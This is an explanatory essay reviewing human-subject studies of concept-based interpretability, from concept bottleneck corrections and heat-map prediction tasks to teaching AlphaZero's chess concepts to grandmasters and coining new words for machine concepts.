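In tests of concept bottleneck models, most corrections come from dataset labels. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from "human intervention", but a script made the corrections by inserting a concept linked to the correct answer. A human reviewer has to recognise the concept, notice the model's mistake and decide to fix it. Researchers have tested whether people can do this by asking them to spot concepts in pictures, predict a model's answers and correct its concept values. One team also tried to teach people concepts that only a machine had.

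### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people online and showed each person ten photographs of places. Participants ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32. The screen then showed a score for each of four types of place, calculated by adding up the weights of the ticked concepts. A bed, for example, might count strongly towards "bedroom" and a sofa against it. Participants then chose which type of place they thought the model had picked. A comparison group saw example photographs of each type instead of concepts.

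| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

In the concept groups, a participant's prediction was the place that scored highest based on the concepts they ticked. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks led to the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. The drop to about 64% therefore came entirely from mistakes in recognising things like beds and sofas. Scores varied so much between people that the concept groups' small lead over example photographs could be due to chance.

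Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, while the usual list for bird photographs has 112. The limit of 32 mainly reflects what participants said they preferred, since they were already worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8.

The researchers also asked whether a network could plausibly use the concepts in its explanation. Explaining "bathroom" by toilets, showers and bathtubs suggests that the network detects those objects first. They measured how well classifiers could detect each thing, on a scale that adjusts for how common it is. "Bathroom" scored 43%, "toilet" 40%, "shower" 19% and "bathtub" 11%. The median score was 8% for concepts and 38% for places. The comparison favours places, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier. Still, a network that detects bathtubs poorly is unlikely to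 rely on them to recognise bathrooms.

The name researchers give a concept can also depend on the pictures they use to choose it. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units in one network using two collections of photographs, and 60 of the units got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second, so a person who can recognise pool tables could still misunderstand that unit.

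### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands what a model responds to should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 people. Participants studied five pictures with the model's answers and a heat map showing which parts of each picture mattered most. They then predicted the model's answers to seven new pictures without heat maps, and repeated the procedure twice with different pictures.

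One group saw no heat maps. Another saw maps that were unrelated to the model and highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture, to control for the possibility that any extra information makes people pay more attention. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds. The last column is for the best of the six kinds of real heat map.

| Task | No heat map | Unrelated heat map | Best real heat map |
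|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Two species of fox | 60% | 56% | 60% |

Heat maps made it easy to see that the husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow. They also helped people without botanical training pick up the leaf classifier's strategy. None of the heat maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show where to look but not what to look for. If two foxes differ in the shape of their ears, a map that highlights the ears doesn't show which shape matters.

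A named concept could supply the missing information, but this experiment did not test any. Colin and colleagues cite another study, with artificial pictures, in which concept-based explanations did not help people find the features biasing a model. In their own results, the standard measure of whether a heat map is faithful to the model did not predict which maps helped people, which is a reason not to replace participants with an automatic score.

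### Correcting a model's concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to correct a model's concept values. In their first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The model showed its diagnosis and its values for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale".

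Seven of the 12 doctors changed at least one concept value. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Doctors who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of cases when they changed a concept and in 82% when they changed none. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly, so Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helps people trust a model about as much as its accuracy warrants. But doctors may have examined the concepts more closely because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

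In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts behind the advice, such as the total value of a player's cards, significantly improved their moves. With an accurate model, people who saw the concepts chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the advice. People who changed concept values did not do significantly better than those who didn't. They agreed with the model more often, but partly because the scoring counted a move as agreement if it matched the advice either before or after the change. Each group had only 13 people.

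*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* describes a much larger experiment. Each of its 705 participants classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs of sparrows as one of two species. The researchers chose the items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly, limited the list of concepts to six, and randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of support.

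| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among people given the three kinds of support, and even the best groups were only slightly more accurate than the model alone. Seeing the concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. For sparrows, these groups did not differ significantly.

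When participants changed a concept value, it was usually an incorrect one. For sparrow photographs, they changed 33% of the incorrect values and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts like "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. They left most errors unchanged, even though the screen showed only six concepts. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did, and the average was about one change per sparrow photograph.

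Excluding people who never changed a concept raises the last group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than that of the group that saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But this compares the more engaged members of one group with everyone in the other. The researchers point out that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so engagement is unlikely to explain the whole result. Comparing the full groups is still safer, and it shows no significant benefit from letting people make corrections.

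Corrections helped more in a document recommender described by Furby and colleagues. Its accuracy rose by 20% to 47% when users edited its concept values, presumably because they knew their own interests better than the system did. Value judgments may be similar in one respect, because people have special authority about what they care about, but they have no such authority about an action's consequences.

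### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The people in these studies worked with concepts that already had names. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts that only a machine had and teach them to people. They used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays at a superhuman level.

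Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible sequences of moves. The researchers compared the sequence it preferred with worse ones from the same position. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the better and worse sequences, they looked for a direction v that satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

while keeping the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that v involves few units. Such a direction tracks something that the better plan has more of throughout. Reversing the inequality finds things that AlphaZero avoids.

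This method produces many directions, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- Novelty: they kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

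In a position that illustrates one of these concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so AlphaZero could come out ahead a few moves later with a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

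Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally attempted new puzzles. The researchers did not name the concepts, give explanations, or tell the grandmasters which puzzles illustrated the same concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
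|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because with that mixture of gains and losses the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would easily explain, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

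It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just learned to expect quiet, unnatural-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, though they think players this experienced are less likely to need such a hint. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers did run that control with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random ones. But training on a concept also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

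### Whether machine concepts need new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cites an earlier version of the chess study as evidence that machines have concepts people lack but can learn. It argues that people should coin words for such concepts. A word is short enough to use often and can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A name like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that the machine's concept may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

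Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any unfamiliar concept with existing words, but say the descriptions could be long and cumbersome. Their argument therefore shows that new words would be useful, but it doesn't establish the title's claim that people can't understand AI without them.

The chess experiment supports their premise better than their remedy of new words, since the grandmasters improved by studying examples, without new words. But words might have helped them discuss the concepts afterwards. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and say it may not be immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A grandmaster who can find the right move but can't say what it illustrates would struggle to explain the concept to a colleague or object to it in a report.

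Existing vocabulary also covers more of AlphaZero than the title implies. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's representations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The accuracy could also drop because those layers discard information that the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

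Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) put the proposal into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. For each behaviour they wanted, such as flattery or very short answers, they added a new word to Google's small Gemma model. They then adjusted only the numbers that represent that word, until using the word in a request produced the behaviour. Across seven behaviours, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

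The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. Longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, so they captured much of the words' effect on the model. But they could still mislead a person. The model described the word for incorrect answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent ones, which many readers would not take to include fluent but false answers.

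Gemma suggested an even stranger synonym, "lack", for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16, and the same request shortened the answers of a larger Google model. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. It is good evidence that a familiar word can affect a model in ways people would not expect, so a description that works on the model may not work on people who read it. The researchers scored these behaviours by counting words or sentences, or by asking another model to rate them. To find out whether the descriptions help people, they would need to ask participants to use them to predict the model's answers.

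### Judging whether to act on a concept

None of these experiments measured whether people can judge if a model should act on a value. A person can recognise a concept without being able to make that judgment. In the photograph, heat-map and chess experiments, the right answer was whatever the model had chosen, so a participant who correctly predicted a harmful decision would have got full marks. In the studies of skin conditions, Blackjack, emails and sparrows, the right answer was a diagnosis, a move from a strategy guide or a label.

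Two earlier experiments came closer. As Colin and colleagues describe, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked people whether they trusted a husky classifier before and after seeing explanations. The explanations helped people notice that it treated snow as evidence of a wolf, a bias most people can recognize as a mistake. Furby and colleagues describe a study in which people chose which concepts to remove from a model whose inputs had changed since training. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as retraining. Both experiments concerned whether a model should rely on a concept, but only for the sake of accuracy.

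Chess would allow a stricter test. Researchers could show grandmasters the queen sacrifice in two positions, one where Black's pawn has advanced and one where it hasn't, and ask whether AlphaZero should play it. A player who had only learned to recognise the plan might approve it both times, while one who understood when it works would reject it in the second position. A chess engine could check the answers. There is no such engine for a concept like fairness, so researchers would have to compare people's first judgments of an action with their judgments after learning how it affected everyone involved.
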